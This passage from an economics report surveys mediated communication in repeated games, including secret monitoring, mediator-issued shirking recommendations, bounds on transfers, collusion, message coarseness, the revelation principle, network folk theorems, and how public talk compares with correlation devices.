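Longer vectors also make the condition easier to satisfy. When all players have private signals, Rahman finds that the condition holds for almost all signal distributions if |A_i| × |S_i| ≤ |A_−i| × |S_−i| for every player i. Obara's similar inequality, for reports at the end of a block, has only |S_−i| on the right. Two players with two actions and two signals each satisfy Rahman's inequality, since 4 ≤ 4, but not Obara's. Even if only one player receives a signal, and it takes only two values, almost all distributions work as long as the other players have enough actions.

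Rahman shows that Robinson can monitor Friday without an endless chain of further monitors. If a deviation by Robinson from monitoring is detectable, payments can deter it. If it is undetectable, his reports have the same probabilities as before whatever Friday does, so they still expose Friday's shirking, and the mediator can let Robinson deviate. Robinson may have another undetectable deviation from this new behavior, but with finitely many actions he must eventually reach behavior from which no undetectable deviation is profitable. The mediator can therefore approach a prescribed play, whatever the players' preferences, exactly when every deviation from that play is detectable. Deviations from the occasional monitoring need not be detectable.

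For particular preferences, it is not enough that every profitable deviation is detectable. Suppose that Friday can also play solitaire, which looks exactly like working to Robinson. Solitaire takes Friday as much effort as work if Robinson rests, but none if Robinson monitors. When Robinson always rests, Friday's only profitable deviations involve shirking, which monitoring would expose. But if Robinson monitors, however rarely, Friday prefers solitaire to work, and no payment can change that.

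### Telling two workers apart

Robinson is paid from outside the group, but players in a repeated game have to reward one another, and they need transfers to do so without waste. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) requires that profitable deviations be "attributable", meaning that the group can identify at least one player as innocent under some behavior. As with detection, the mediator can use different behavior for different deviations.

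In the joint-project example, no transfer between players 1 and 2 could deter both from shirking. A mediator can make the problem solvable by secretly telling each of them, independently with probability μ, to shirk.

| Recommendations to players 1 and 2 | Success if both obey | Success if player 1 disobeys | Success if player 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, work | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work, shirk | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
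| Shirk, work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shirk, shirk | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When one player is told to work and the other to shirk, disobedience by the first makes success less likely and disobedience by the second makes it more likely. Rahman's *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* uses this difference in a partnership with a public signal, and the same transfers work here. The mediator announces the recommendations at the end of each period. If they were the same, neither player pays. If they differed, the player told to shirk pays the other w after a success and receives w after a failure.

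Consider a player with the recommendation to work. Shirking gains 1 today. With probability μ the other player's recommendation is to shirk, and success then has probability 0.5 if the first player obeys, so the expected transfer is zero. If the first player shirks, success has probability 0.2, and the expected transfer is 0.2w − 0.8w = −0.6w. Obedience is therefore best if

0.6 × μ × w ≥ 1, or w ≥ 1.67/μ.

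A player whose recommendation is to shirk has no reason to work, because working would cost 1 and raise the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.8 when success means paying w. Player 3 neither pays nor receives anything, so player 3 loses nothing by reporting honestly.

The transfers cancel on average, which leaves only the cost of the shirking that the mediator recommends. Both players work with probability (1 − μ)² and get 1 each. A given player is the lone shirker with probability μ(1 − μ) and gets 2, and is the lone worker with the same probability and gets −1. If both shirk, they get nothing. Each player's average payoff is

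(1 − μ)² + μ(1 − μ) × (2 − 1) = 1 − μ.

With μ = 0.1, the transfer is 16.7 and each player gets 0.9, compared with 0.33 under the joint punishment that deterred shirking in a single period. The payoff approaches 1 as μ approaches 0.

*Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) does the same for a team of any size, using what it calls a secret principal. The mediator usually tells everyone to work. Occasionally it picks one member at random and secretly tells that member to shirk and to pay all the others if the team's output is good. The others work because any of their colleagues might be the secret principal, and the principal shirks because working would make the payment more likely. This solves the problem in Radner and colleagues, where payments that depended only on output could not make the partnership efficient.

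With only two players who report on each other, the mediator may detect a deviation but not know who deviated. Suppose that Ben ignores his signals about Ann and tosses a coin to decide whether to report good or bad. His reports are then bad half the time, whatever the mediator told Ann. The same is true if Ben reports honestly but Ann shirks whenever the mediator tells her to work. The mediator cannot tell these deviations apart, so transfers between the partners cannot deter Ann without rewarding Ben for lying. The partners need a third player, or they have to rely on punishments at the end of a long block.

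Rahman shows that in the partners' game with a public signal and very short periods, the folk theorem fails if and only if x₀ = x₁ = x₂, where x₂, x₁ and x₀ are the average speeds at which the signal moves when two, one or none of the partners work. Otherwise, sufficiently patient partners with a mediator can come arbitrarily close to full cooperation.

The condition allows cases in which shirking can't be detected when both partners are supposed to work. Suppose one worker is enough for the project, so that x₂ = x₁, but the signal moves more slowly if nobody works. If the mediator always recommended work to both, either could shirk unnoticed. Because the mediator sometimes tells one of them to shirk, a partner told to work might be the only worker, and shirking would then slow the signal. Transfers deter shirking as before. Rahman calls this secret monitoring.

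Transfers fail if the signal does not move steadily in one direction as more partners work. In the previous section's example, a good signal has probability 0.6 if the partners choose the same action and 0.5 if they do not. A partner who always does the opposite of the recommendation lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 when the recommendations agree and raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 when they differ. Since the effect is the same whichever partner does this, the mediator cannot rule out any partner as the deviator and has to use infrequent coordination instead.

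### Where the money comes from

Robinson's contract and the secret principal assume that payments can be as large as necessary. The payments that depend on the tests must grow without limit as the tests become rarer. Rahman shows that if no payment can exceed a limit z, the mediator can deter a deviation plan if its expected gain is at most z times the change it causes in the probabilities of the reports, summed over all reports and averaged over the recommendations. Outcomes that the mediator could approach only with ever larger payments are then out of reach.

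In a repeated game, continuation payoffs limit the size of transfers. A transfer of w in units of today's payoff requires a change of (1 − δ)w/δ in continuation payoff. Suppose players 1 and 2 can move at most 0.1 between them after any period. If δ = 0.99, w can be at most 9.9, so μ must be at least 0.17 and each player gets 0.83. If δ = 0.999, μ can fall to 0.017 and each gets 0.98. Patience can therefore substitute for unlimited money, but only where continuation payoffs can move in the required direction. Robinson's rewards must come out of someone's future payoff, and a player who already has the highest feasible payoff cannot receive more.

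Rahman treats virtual enforcement as describing what very patient players can reach, but he leaves its exact relation to repeated games for later research. Obara and Rahman prove a folk theorem with a mediator who reveals recommendations and reports only at the end of each block. Their theorem requires a stronger condition on the signals than is needed to approximate an outcome with unlimited transfers.

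### Who watches the mediator

The mediator in these schemes keeps its recommendations private, announces them truthfully afterwards and has no stake in the outcome. Aoyagi acknowledges that he assumes away the mediator's own incentives. Rahman shows why neither party can take over the mediator's job. If Robinson paid Friday out of his own pocket, he would never confirm that Friday had worked. If Friday gave himself secret recommendations and paid Robinson for matching them, he would disobey them so that Robinson's report would not match.

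A mediator has less reason to cheat if the payments cancel among the players, as they do in the joint project, because it never pays or receives anything. The players can also do part of the mediator's work by choosing at random themselves and registering their intended actions before they act. If they registered only after seeing the signals, a player could take a third, more attractive action and then claim to have played whichever action earns a payment. Players who randomize must be exactly indifferent between the actions they choose from, whereas a mediator can give them strict incentives to obey.

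Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that Rahman's method is vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the monitored person. He studies a chain in which each monitor checks the one before. A monitor who catches the previous one making a false accusation can sell his silence, unless the reward for exposing it is at least as large as the accuser's fine. A reward that large tempts the monitor to accuse without looking, so the fine for doing that must be larger still, and so must the next reward. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and rewards have any fixed limit, nobody in the chain investigates honestly. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically, although his result assumes that people have no ethical motives and can always strike a corrupt bargain with their neighbor in the chain.

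### Players who share their recommendations

The simplest way for the players to defeat a secret test is for Friday to reveal his recommendation to Robinson. Robinson can then rest and report whatever matches it, and Friday can shirk and still get paid. Both avoid effort, and the mediator receives exactly the reports that honest players would have sent. No payment scheme can deter this joint deviation, because it is undetectable whatever the mediator recommends.

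Rahman gives two partial answers to the problem that Friday could tell Robinson what the mediator recommended. First, Friday's message is cheap talk, and it is an equilibrium for Robinson to ignore it. Second, the mediator can change the payments so that Friday gains when Robinson wrongly reports that Friday worked. Friday then has no reason to tell Robinson the truth about his recommendation. But Robinson could still buy evidence of what the mediator told Friday.

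Transfers between the players give better protection, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In the joint project with μ = 0.1, suppose player 2 is told to shirk and player 1 is told to work. If player 2 falsely says, "I have to work too," and player 1 believes it, player 1 expects no transfer and shirks. Success becomes less likely, and player 2 gains 10 in expected transfers while losing 2 from player 1's shirking. Player 1 therefore has good reason not to believe player 2. Obara and Rahman make the same point about a variant of Robinson and Friday in which all payments pass between the two.

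Rahman also asks when payments can deter every group of players that pools its information and acts as one. Each group's deviations must be detectable. One player may belong to several groups, and one group's deviations must also not cancel the evidence of another's. Robinson and Friday fail this test because Robinson's report is the only evidence about either of them. Rahman finds that collusion-proof payments become possible when a worker named Saturday is added, whose effort Robinson can also observe.

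## How rich the messages must be

The schemes so far let players report their signals exactly. Many real channels allow less detail. An online buyer may have to choose between a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and a firm may be willing to tell its rivals that its sales fell but not by how much. Coarse messages leave out some of the information in the signals, so a deviation that the full signals would reveal may go undetected.

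### Messages and signals

If everyone complies and each player i uses the reporting rule ρ_i, the probability of the messages m is

p̃(m|a, ρ) = Σ p(s|a),

where the sum runs over all signals s that the rules turn into m. The conditions for detecting a deviation and for tracing it to a player now have to hold for p̃, because the group never sees s. A deviation that changes the probabilities of the messages must have changed those of the signals too. The reverse can fail, because changes in the signals may cancel out when one message stands for several of them.

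McLean and colleagues let the players use any finite set of messages M_i, and they note that M_i = S_i, with one message for each signal, supports the largest set of equilibria. If an equilibrium uses other messages, the players can report their signals instead, and the group can translate each report into the message that the old rule prescribed for that signal. Honest reports then have the same consequences as before, and a false report has the same consequences as some message that the player could have sent before but had no reason to send. Further messages would only add ways to deviate, as long as the players do not randomize and have only their signals to report.

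The argument also works for equilibria in which every consequential lie must leave the liar worse off. If the old rule gave two signals the same message, a player can now misreport one as the other. But this lie doesn't change any player's future, and McLean and colleagues exempt such lies from the requirement.

Players do not have to use every message they have, and sometimes they should not. Suppose Ann's good signal about Ben has two versions, and nobody else's signal is related to which version she sees. If the group asks her which one she saw, she can pick an answer at random with the usual frequencies, and nobody can tell. This lie violates the condition for strict incentives. The players avoid the problem by agreeing that Ann sends the same report for both versions.

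Two messages are enough for a witness if the player under observation has only one way to deviate, as Ann and Ben do. One message covers all the signals that the deviation makes more likely, and the other covers the rest. With two possible deviations, two messages may be too few. Merging signals also loses nothing if their relative probabilities stay the same whatever the player does.

### One witness and three signals

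Suppose only Carol gets a signal about what Ben does, and the signal is red, blue or green. Ben can deviate in two ways, or choose between them at random.

| Signal | Ben obeys | First deviation | Second deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Green | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If Carol reports the color, any deviation by Ben can be detected. Only the first deviation leaves the probability of red at 0.5, and it lowers the probability of blue from 0.3 to 0.1. If Carol has only two messages, she can separate any one of the three colors from the other two. She can also randomize, as in the last row of the next table, where she always raises an alarm after red, never after blue and half the time after green.

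| Carol's message tells the group | Ben obeys | First deviation | Second deviation | What Ben can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the signal was red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | The first deviation |
| Whether it was blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | The first deviation 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent |
| Whether it was green | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | The first deviation three times in seven and the second four times in seven |
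| A randomized alarm | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.625 | Nothing |

Each fixed grouping leaves some deviation or mixture of deviations undetected. The randomized alarm detects them all, because each of the two deviations makes the alarm more likely, and so does any mixture of them.

Adding noise to a report can make it more useful, because a fixed grouping has to treat green exactly like red or exactly like blue, when the fine after green should lie between the other two. With three messages, the group could deter deviations that gain Ben 1 by fining him 17.5 after red, 5 after green and nothing after blue. Carol can match these fines on average with an alarm that carries a fine of 17.5. She always raises it after red, never after blue, and two times in seven after green, since two sevenths of 17.5 is 5. Whatever Ben does, his expected fine is the same as with three messages, and so is the range over which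 his continuation payoff must vary. Raising the alarm half the time after green also works, but it makes the second deviation harder to detect, so the fine must then be 40.

The same replacement works for any scheme of fines that depends on one witness's signal, because a lottery between the largest and smallest fines can replace any fine in between. If Carol also has to judge Ann, she may need a second alarm, because the fines that deter Ben may not deter Ann.

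Carol must be willing to randomize, which she is if her payoff does not depend on her report, as in Kandori and Matsushima's scheme. McLean and colleagues use strict equilibria, which rule out this indifference, so she would not randomize there.

### Two witnesses whose signals count only together

The lottery can fail when the evidence lies in how two witnesses' signals fit together. Suppose Ann and Carol each see a red, blue or green signal about Ben. If he obeys, their signals are independent and each color is equally likely, so every pair of colors has probability 1/9. Ben now has three deviations, one for each color. The red deviation produces these pairs:

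- Both witnesses see red with probability 3/9.
- One sees blue and the other green with probability 4/9.
- Both see blue with probability 1/9, and both see green with probability 1/9.

The blue and green deviations follow the same pattern with the colors exchanged. Each witness still sees each color a third of the time, so neither can tell alone whether Ben deviated. If both report their colors, the group only has to check whether the two match. They match with probability 3/9 if Ben obeys and 5/9 after any of the deviations, so any mixture of the deviations is also detectable.

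Now each witness has only two messages, and both use the kind of alarm that worked for Carol alone. They raise it for certain after red, half the time after blue and never after green. Each witness's own alarm rate is the same whatever Ben does, so only the rate at which both raise the alarm can reveal a deviation. That rate is 0.25 if Ben obeys, 0.36 after the red or the green deviation and 0.19 after the blue one. If Ben chooses the blue deviation two thirds of the time and the red one otherwise, the rate is 0.25 again and he escapes detection.

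No other alarm probabilities solve the problem. Let r and b be the amounts by which red and blue raise Ann's alarm probability above its level after green, and let r′ and b′ be the same for Carol. The red, blue and green deviations change the joint alarm rate by one ninth of 2rr′ − c, 2bb′ − c and c respectively, where c = rb′ + br′. If all three changes had the same sign, 4rr′bb′ would be larger than c². But c² − 4rr′bb′ equals (rb′ − br′)², which is never negative. So at least one change is zero or two have opposite signs, and Ben always has a deviation, or a mixture of deviations, that leaves the rate unchanged.

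Ann and Carol fail because each randomizes based on her own signal, while the fine that deters Ben depends on both signals. Yes-or-no reports are still enough if the two witnesses share a random draw. After Ben has acted, a public lottery picks one of the three colors, and each witness says whether she saw it. The probability of two yeses is 3/27 if Ben obeys and, averaged over the three colors, 5/27 after any deviation. The lottery must come after Ben's action, because if he knew the color in advance, he would choose one of the other two deviations, which the reports would not reveal.

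### What else a message may have to contain

Players who report only at the end of a block need many more messages. Obara requires a message set at least as large as S_i^T, the set of all possible sequences of T signals. With two signals, this means at least 1,024 messages for a block of 10 periods and about 10³⁰ for a block of 100, although a player can send any one of those 10³⁰ messages as 100 yes-or-no answers. During the block, the players send random messages that mean nothing.

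Some rules need far fewer possible messages. If a player is punished only when every signal in the block was bad, the witness only has to report whether that happened. A rule that counts bad signals over 100 periods needs 101 possible messages. Obara's test cannot use such summaries, because it compares the players' reports period by period. Two partners who each report 20 bad circumstances in 100 periods may have named the same 20 periods or 20 different ones, and only the second case is suspicious.

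Players can replace the public lottery in Obara's test by announcing random numbers, which enlarges each message set further, from S_i^T to S_i^T × [0,1]. One way is for all players to announce a number between 0 and 1 at the same time, add the numbers up and keep only the part after the decimal point. If at least one player draws a number uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever the others announce, so no player can influence the lottery alone. The announcements must be simultaneous because a player who spoke last could choose the result.

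When players randomize over actions, they may also have to report what they did. This matters even if everyone sees the same signal, because each player's action is then the only thing the others do not know. Kandori (1999), in *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization*, compared the idea to random auditing, which extracts a lot of information from few observations. In a version of the partnership that Radner and colleagues had found inefficient, he obtained efficient play by having the partners randomize and base their later behavior on both the signal and their own past actions.

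In the earlier example with the actions L, M and R, a mediator secretly told the second agent to play U or D. The second agent can replace the mediator by tossing a coin to choose between U and D and announcing the result after the signal has appeared. The first agent's payments then depend on the announcement as they did on the recommendation. The second agent has no reason to lie if his payoff does not depend on his announcement, but he must also be indifferent between U and D.

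*Randomization, Communication and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) uses communication to prove the folk theorem under much weaker conditions than Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin needed without it. For almost all symmetric games with at least four players, the result holds without their condition on the numbers of actions and signals.

A player's report of their own action is a poor substitute for a recommendation when that player is the one who needs an incentive. Rahman gives an example with one agent, who gets 0 from L, 2 from M and 0 from R. A public signal is always good after L, always bad after R, and equally likely to be either after M. Suppose the agent should play L and R half the time each. A mediator can tell the agent which one to play, then pay for a good signal after recommending L and a bad one after recommending R. Rahman sets the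 payment at 1, but with these payoffs it must be at least 4, because playing M brings 2 and still earns the payment half the time.

If the agent chooses between L and R without a mediator and reports the choice afterwards, no payment deters the agent from playing M. The agent can play M, wait for the signal, and then claim to have played L if the signal is good and R if it is bad. This always earns the full payment plus 2. The report adds no information to the signal because the agent gives whichever answer pays best.

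### What a mediator needs to hear

In many cases, players with a mediator need only simple messages. By the revelation principle, they lose nothing if they tell the mediator only what they privately know and the mediator tells them only which actions to take, so they do not need several rounds of questions and hints. Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson extended this idea to games with several stages in 1986.

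In each period, a player reports the action just taken and the signal just seen, and the mediator then recommends one action. Ann and Ben would each need four possible reports, and the mediator would need two possible recommendations. Block reporting does not require more possible messages, because the mediator can collect a report every period and keep it from the other players until the block ends. The mediator needs the reported action only if the player has disobeyed, because otherwise it already knows the action. Aoyagi's mediator asks only for the signals.

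Forges proved the revelation principle for Nash equilibrium. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) explains her argument, which starts from an equilibrium with an arbitrary system of messages. Suppose each player has a personal assistant who talks to the mediator on the player's behalf. The player tells the assistant everything and follows the assistant's advice, and loses nothing by doing so because the player decides how the assistant behaves. Now merge the assistants with the mediator and fix their behavior as it was in the equilibrium. Each player still reports everything and receives a recommended action, but can no longer change what the assistant does. The players have fewer ways to deviate than before, so honesty and obedience remain best.

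The principle can fail under sequential equilibrium, a stricter standard that requires players to act sensibly even after events that should never happen. A player who sees such an event must form a belief about what went wrong, and that belief must be consistent with rare mistakes. Extra messages make more kinds of mistakes possible, so they can support beliefs that would otherwise be ruled out.

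Sugaya and Wolitzky show this with a game in which the mediator also takes an action:

- Player 1 chooses A, B or C. She gains 1 if her choice differs from the mediator's, but choosing C costs her 3, so she never wants to choose it.
- Player 1 then privately sees a signal, p or n, each with probability one half.
- The mediator chooses A or B.
- Player 2 learns only whether the two choices differ, and decides whether to punish player 1, which lowers her payoff by 1. Punishing costs player 2 1 unless player 1 chose C and saw p, in which case it costs nothing.

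The mediator wants to tell player 1 to play A or B at random and then to match her. The threat of punishment stops player 1 from playing the other action, but player 2 will punish her only if he is certain that she chose C and saw p.

With reports and recommended actions alone, player 2 cannot be certain of p. The mediator can never recommend C, because player 1 would not obey, so player 1 plays C only by mistake. After that mistake she reports whatever makes punishment least likely, whether she saw p or n. Player 2 therefore assigns p a probability of at most one half and refuses to punish.

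An additional message, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call a "free pass," solves the problem. It means that the mediator will almost certainly ignore player 1's later reports, so she has no reason to lie. If player 2 receives a recommendation to punish, he can explain it by a chain of three mistakes: the mediator issued a free pass, player 1 chose C and honestly reported it together with p, and the mediator then used the report after all. Sugaya and Wolitzky give each of these mistakes probability 1/k, and a mistake by player 1 without a free pass probability 1/k⁴. The chain has probability of order 1/k³, so it becomes overwhelmingly more likely than the alternative as k grows without limit. In equilibrium the mediator never issues a free pass, but the message must exist. In this game the mediator could use a recommendation to play C as the free pass, but Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a game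 in which no recommendation can serve as one.

Despite this failure, economists can calculate which outcomes the players can reach by considering only reports and recommendations, even if the players would need an extra message to reach them. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some system of messages supports an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when a Nash equilibrium with only reports and recommendations supports it without any player ever taking a "codominated" action. These are actions that no belief could justify, given what the player knows and the assumption that others will avoid such actions in the future.

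The extra message is also unnecessary if no player can ever be sure that another has deviated. This condition holds in the partner-signal example, because a bad signal can follow either action. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results cover games with finitely many periods, so they do not apply directly to the infinitely repeated game.

### Who can hear whom

All these arrangements assume that every message reaches everyone, or reaches a mediator whom everyone can contact. In a large group, people may see and talk to only a few others, their neighbors. Economists describe such a group as a network with links between neighbors.

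Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies games in which each player's payoff depends on the player's own action and those of the player's neighbors in a network, while everyone can send messages to everyone else. Players observe only their payoffs, which change whenever a neighbor deviates, so a player learns that some neighbor has deviated but not which one. Laclau proves that a folk theorem holds for all such payoff functions exactly when no two players have the same neighbors, not counting each other.

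If two players have different neighbors, someone is linked to only one of them and can report whether the player they are linked to has deviated. If two players have the same neighbors, there may be no one who can tell their deviations apart. Laclau constructs payoffs for which the folk theorem then fails, because a common neighbor who punishes one of the two suspects rewards the other. The theorem therefore fails in a group where everyone is linked to everyone, since all players have the same neighbors.

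The messages are lists of innocent players. Take four players in a line, 1–2–3–4, and suppose player 2 deviates. In the next period the players announce these lists:

- Player 1, whose only neighbor is player 2, clears 1, 3 and 4.
- Player 3, whose neighbors are players 2 and 4, clears 1 and 3.
- Player 4 has noticed nothing and clears 3 and 4.
- Player 2 confesses by clearing 1, 3 and 4.

A player is judged innocent if at least two lists include the player's name. Players 1, 3 and 4 each appear on at least three lists and player 2 on none, so one false list cannot change who is judged innocent. Confession protects the rule against a lying witness. Players who deviated in one period are supposed to admit it in the next, and if someone else lies in that period, the original deviator tells the truth.

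With four players there are 16 possible lists, but the rule uses only three from each player. These lists mean that the player noticed nothing, that a neighbor deviated, or that the player deviated. During punishments, players also announce their randomly drawn actions as they take them.

When player 2 accuses player 1 on the line, the lists do not show whether player 1 deviated or player 2 made a false accusation, because player 1 has no other neighbor. The other players therefore punish both. They can do this because players 1 and 2 have no common neighbor, so nobody has to choose which one to punish.

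Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studies players who see exactly what their neighbors do but can talk only to those neighbors. News reaches everyone else through other players, who can change it along the way. Benso proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the rest connected. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had shown in 1998 that this condition is necessary.

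For example, in the line of four players, only player 2 sees a deviation by player 1, so players 3 and 4 can hear of it only from player 2. If punishing player 1 would lower player 2's payoff, player 2 may keep quiet. Player 2 can also invent a deviation, and player 3 has no way to check. In a 2-connected network of three or more players, any two players lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them by two separate routes around it, and a single liar can block only one.

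| Network | No two players have the same neighbors (Laclau) | 2-connected (Benso) |
|---|---|---|
| Four players in a line | Yes | No |
| Four players in a ring | No | Yes |
| Five players in a ring | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more players, all linked to each other | No | Yes |

Adding links to a network can never make it violate Benso's condition, since they only create more paths for information to travel, but it can make it violate Laclau's, because two players may end up with the same neighbors.

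A second path is not enough by itself, because a player who hears conflicting reports from the left and right must decide which to believe. Benso's players attach a new random number, called an authentication key, to every message, and send the same message and key to all their neighbors. A neighbor who knows that the message is false sends the sender's name and key around the ring the other way, and a neighbor who has no objection sends a random number in place of the key. The player who received the message compares the two numbers and ignores the message if they match, because a match means that one of the sender's neighbors is objecting. A player further along the other path cannot discredit a true message, because only the sender's neighbors know the key.

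Benso proves that if at most one player departs from these rules in any period, nobody ever believes a false accusation, and true ones reach everyone. If the longest ring in the network has n′ players, true accusations do so within 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3) periods, which is 15 for five players in a ring and 120 for ten. The messages are long because players must also pass on the keys they receive from others. In the ring of five, one message can have up to 48 entries, each with a name, a period and a number. There must also be many possible keys. With only a thousand, a random number would match the key one time in a thousand, and the player would reject a true accusation.

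## Mediated communication compared with cheap talk and correlated equilibrium

The arrangements in this report differ in what they receive from the players and what they send them. Françoise Forges's *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* classifies devices by how long they keep receiving messages from the players. They range from correlation devices, which never receive any, to communication devices, which receive one from each player before every period.

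| Arrangement | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Public talk | Every player's report | All the reports, to everyone |
| Correlation device | Nothing | A private instruction to each player |
| Mediator | Every player's report, privately | A private instruction to each player, which can depend on all past reports |

Players can always ignore messages, so whatever they can achieve in silence they can also achieve with public talk or with a correlation device. A mediator can imitate public talk by passing every report on to everyone, and it can imitate a correlation device by ignoring the reports. For any discount factor, the sets of equilibrium payoffs are therefore nested in two chains:

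silence ⊆ public talk ⊆ mediator

silence ⊆ correlation device ⊆ mediator

Aoyagi compares the step from public to mediated talk with the step from Nash to correlated equilibrium. Moving from silence to cheap talk can enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs, and so can moving from cheap talk to mediated talk. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, identify games in which players can get nearly efficient payoffs with cheap talk but not without it.

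Neither public talk nor a correlation device is always better. Suppose two drivers repeatedly meet at a crossing, and neither ever learns what the other did. Each can wait or go. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, each gets 0. A correlation device picks "both wait", "only the first goes" or "only the second goes" with equal probability, and tells each driver only his or her own part. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, and gets 7 by going and 6 by waiting. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, and expects 4 from waiting and 3.5 from going. So both obey, and each gets 5 on average.

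Public talk cannot do as well here. After any public conversation, both drivers have heard the same things and neither has private information about what the other will do, so they must play a Nash equilibrium of the crossing game. The best equal payoff from such equilibria is 4.67, even if the drivers use the conversation to choose among them. They get it when each waits with probability two thirds.

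In the joint-project example, players 1 and 2 do better with talk than with a correlation device. They see nothing, and only player 3 sees whether the project succeeds. With a correlation device and no messages, nothing that players 1 and 2 do can affect what happens to them later, so both shirk forever and get 0. If player 3 announces the outcomes publicly, a joint punishment in every period gives them 0.33 each, and reporting in long blocks gives them close to 1 if they are very patient.

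### A buyer and a seller

Aoyagi compares public and mediated talk in a game with one buyer and one seller. The buyer decides whether to buy, and the seller decides at the same time whether to make an effort or shirk. Aoyagi only ranks the payoffs, but the following numbers fit his ranking, with the buyer's payoff first:

| | Seller makes an effort | Seller shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer buys | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
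| Buyer does not buy | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The seller sees exactly whether the buyer bought. The buyer gets a noisy signal of quality, and this signal is low with probability 0.99 if the seller shirked and 0.01 if he made an effort. If the game is played once, there is no sale, because the seller would shirk.

Compte showed that when two players with independent signals communicate through public reports, there is a limit on their payoffs that does not depend on their patience. In this game, the buyer can get at most half of what the seller gets. To prove this, let v_B and v_S be the buyer's and seller's payoffs, and let D be the largest value of v_B − v_S/2 in any equilibrium in which play depends only on the public reports.

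- As with Ann's reports when the signals were independent, the buyer's report cannot change her own expected continuation payoff, or she would always send the report that pays better. Her expected payoff is therefore the same as if she sent "low" as often as she would after the seller had shirked.
- The seller can shirk in any period. He must therefore get at least his payoff today from shirking, plus the continuation payoff that follows the reports about a shirker.
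- Both continuation payoffs now come from the same distribution of reports, and after each report the continuation is itself an equilibrium, with v_B − v_S/2 no larger than D.

When the buyer is supposed to buy and the seller to make an effort, the buyer gets 1 today and the seller could get 2. Therefore

v_B − v_S/2 ≤ (1 − δ) × (1 − 2/2) + δD = δD.

The other prescribed actions give 0 or −2 in place of 1 − 2/2, so they cannot raise the bound. Hence D ≤ δD, which implies D ≤ 0.

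The efficient outcome gives both players 1, which violates the limit. The buyer can get at most 0.6, with 1.2 for the seller. The result does not depend on δ or the signal's error rate, so greater patience and better signals do not help. The buyer gets 1 only if she always buys from a seller who always makes an effort. Any punishment of the seller would therefore push the buyer's payoff below 1, and she would not send a bad report that lowered her own payoff.

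A mediator can get close to the efficient outcome. Suppose it always tells the buyer to buy and, with probability 0.05, secretly tells the seller to shirk. If the buyer's report does not match the seller's instruction, the mediator ends trade for good with some probability. A seller who disobeys an instruction to make an effort gains 1 and raises the probability of a mismatch from 0.01 to 0.99, so a mismatch must lower his expected payoff by 1/0.98, or 1.02. After a low signal, the buyer thinks that the seller was told to shirk with probability 0.84, so an honest report is more likely to match. After a high signal, she is almost certain that he was told to make an effort. The buyer gets 0.89 and the seller 1.04, and a δ of about one half is enough.

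The mediator only has to recommend shirking slightly more often than the signal is wrong, so both payoffs can approach 1 as errors become rarer. By Aoyagi's general theorem, patient players can approach any feasible payoffs that give both more than 0.

Public talk can also support payoffs beyond the limit if the seller tests the buyer himself. Aoyagi's proof assumes that each player takes a fixed action in each period. The argument still holds if the seller randomizes and the players report only their signals, but it fails if he also announces what he did. Suppose he shirks 5 percent of the time and announces his action at the same moment as the buyer reports the quality. Whenever he announces that he shirked, he transfers 1 of continuation payoff to her, and a mismatch again lowers his payoff by 1.02. He gets 0.99 whether he makes an effort and says so, shirks and admits it, or shirks and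 lies about it. The buyer reports honestly for the same reason as before and gets about 0.94. These payoffs are well beyond Compte's limit, provided that the players are patient enough for continuation payoffs to vary by these amounts. But the seller is indifferent among these choices, whereas a mediator can make him strictly prefer to obey.

How much the difference matters depends on how much one trusts equilibria that rely on players' indifference. *(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton 2026) proves that if players' preferences are even slightly private, a player's behavior generally cannot depend on private information that has no bearing on the player's payoff. When a buyer is sure that the seller made an effort, the buyer's quality signal is such information. The result also holds when players talk through a mediator, but they can avoid it if their information is slightly correlated. Secret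 instructions to shirk create such a correlation between the buyer's signal and what the seller was told.

Aoyagi applies his comparison to Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's argument that a seller will maintain quality because cheated buyers can organize a boycott. The argument assumes that buyers willingly reveal bad quality, even though they would lose future trade in a boycott. This objection is strongest with a single buyer. A seller with two buyers could respond to a complaint from one by serving the other better, as in the three-partner scheme, and the buyer who complained would lose nothing.

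### What a correlation device can do without reports

A device that takes no reports does surprisingly well when there are only two players. Lehrer's *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* studies players who do not discount and care only about their long-run average payoff, so they can spend any finite number of periods checking on each other without lowering that average.

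Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, explain when a deviation escapes such checks. A deviation from one action to another is undetectable, whatever the other player does, if it meets two conditions:

- It leaves the other player's signals unchanged, whatever the other player does.
- It gives the deviator at least as much information as the prescribed action would have done.

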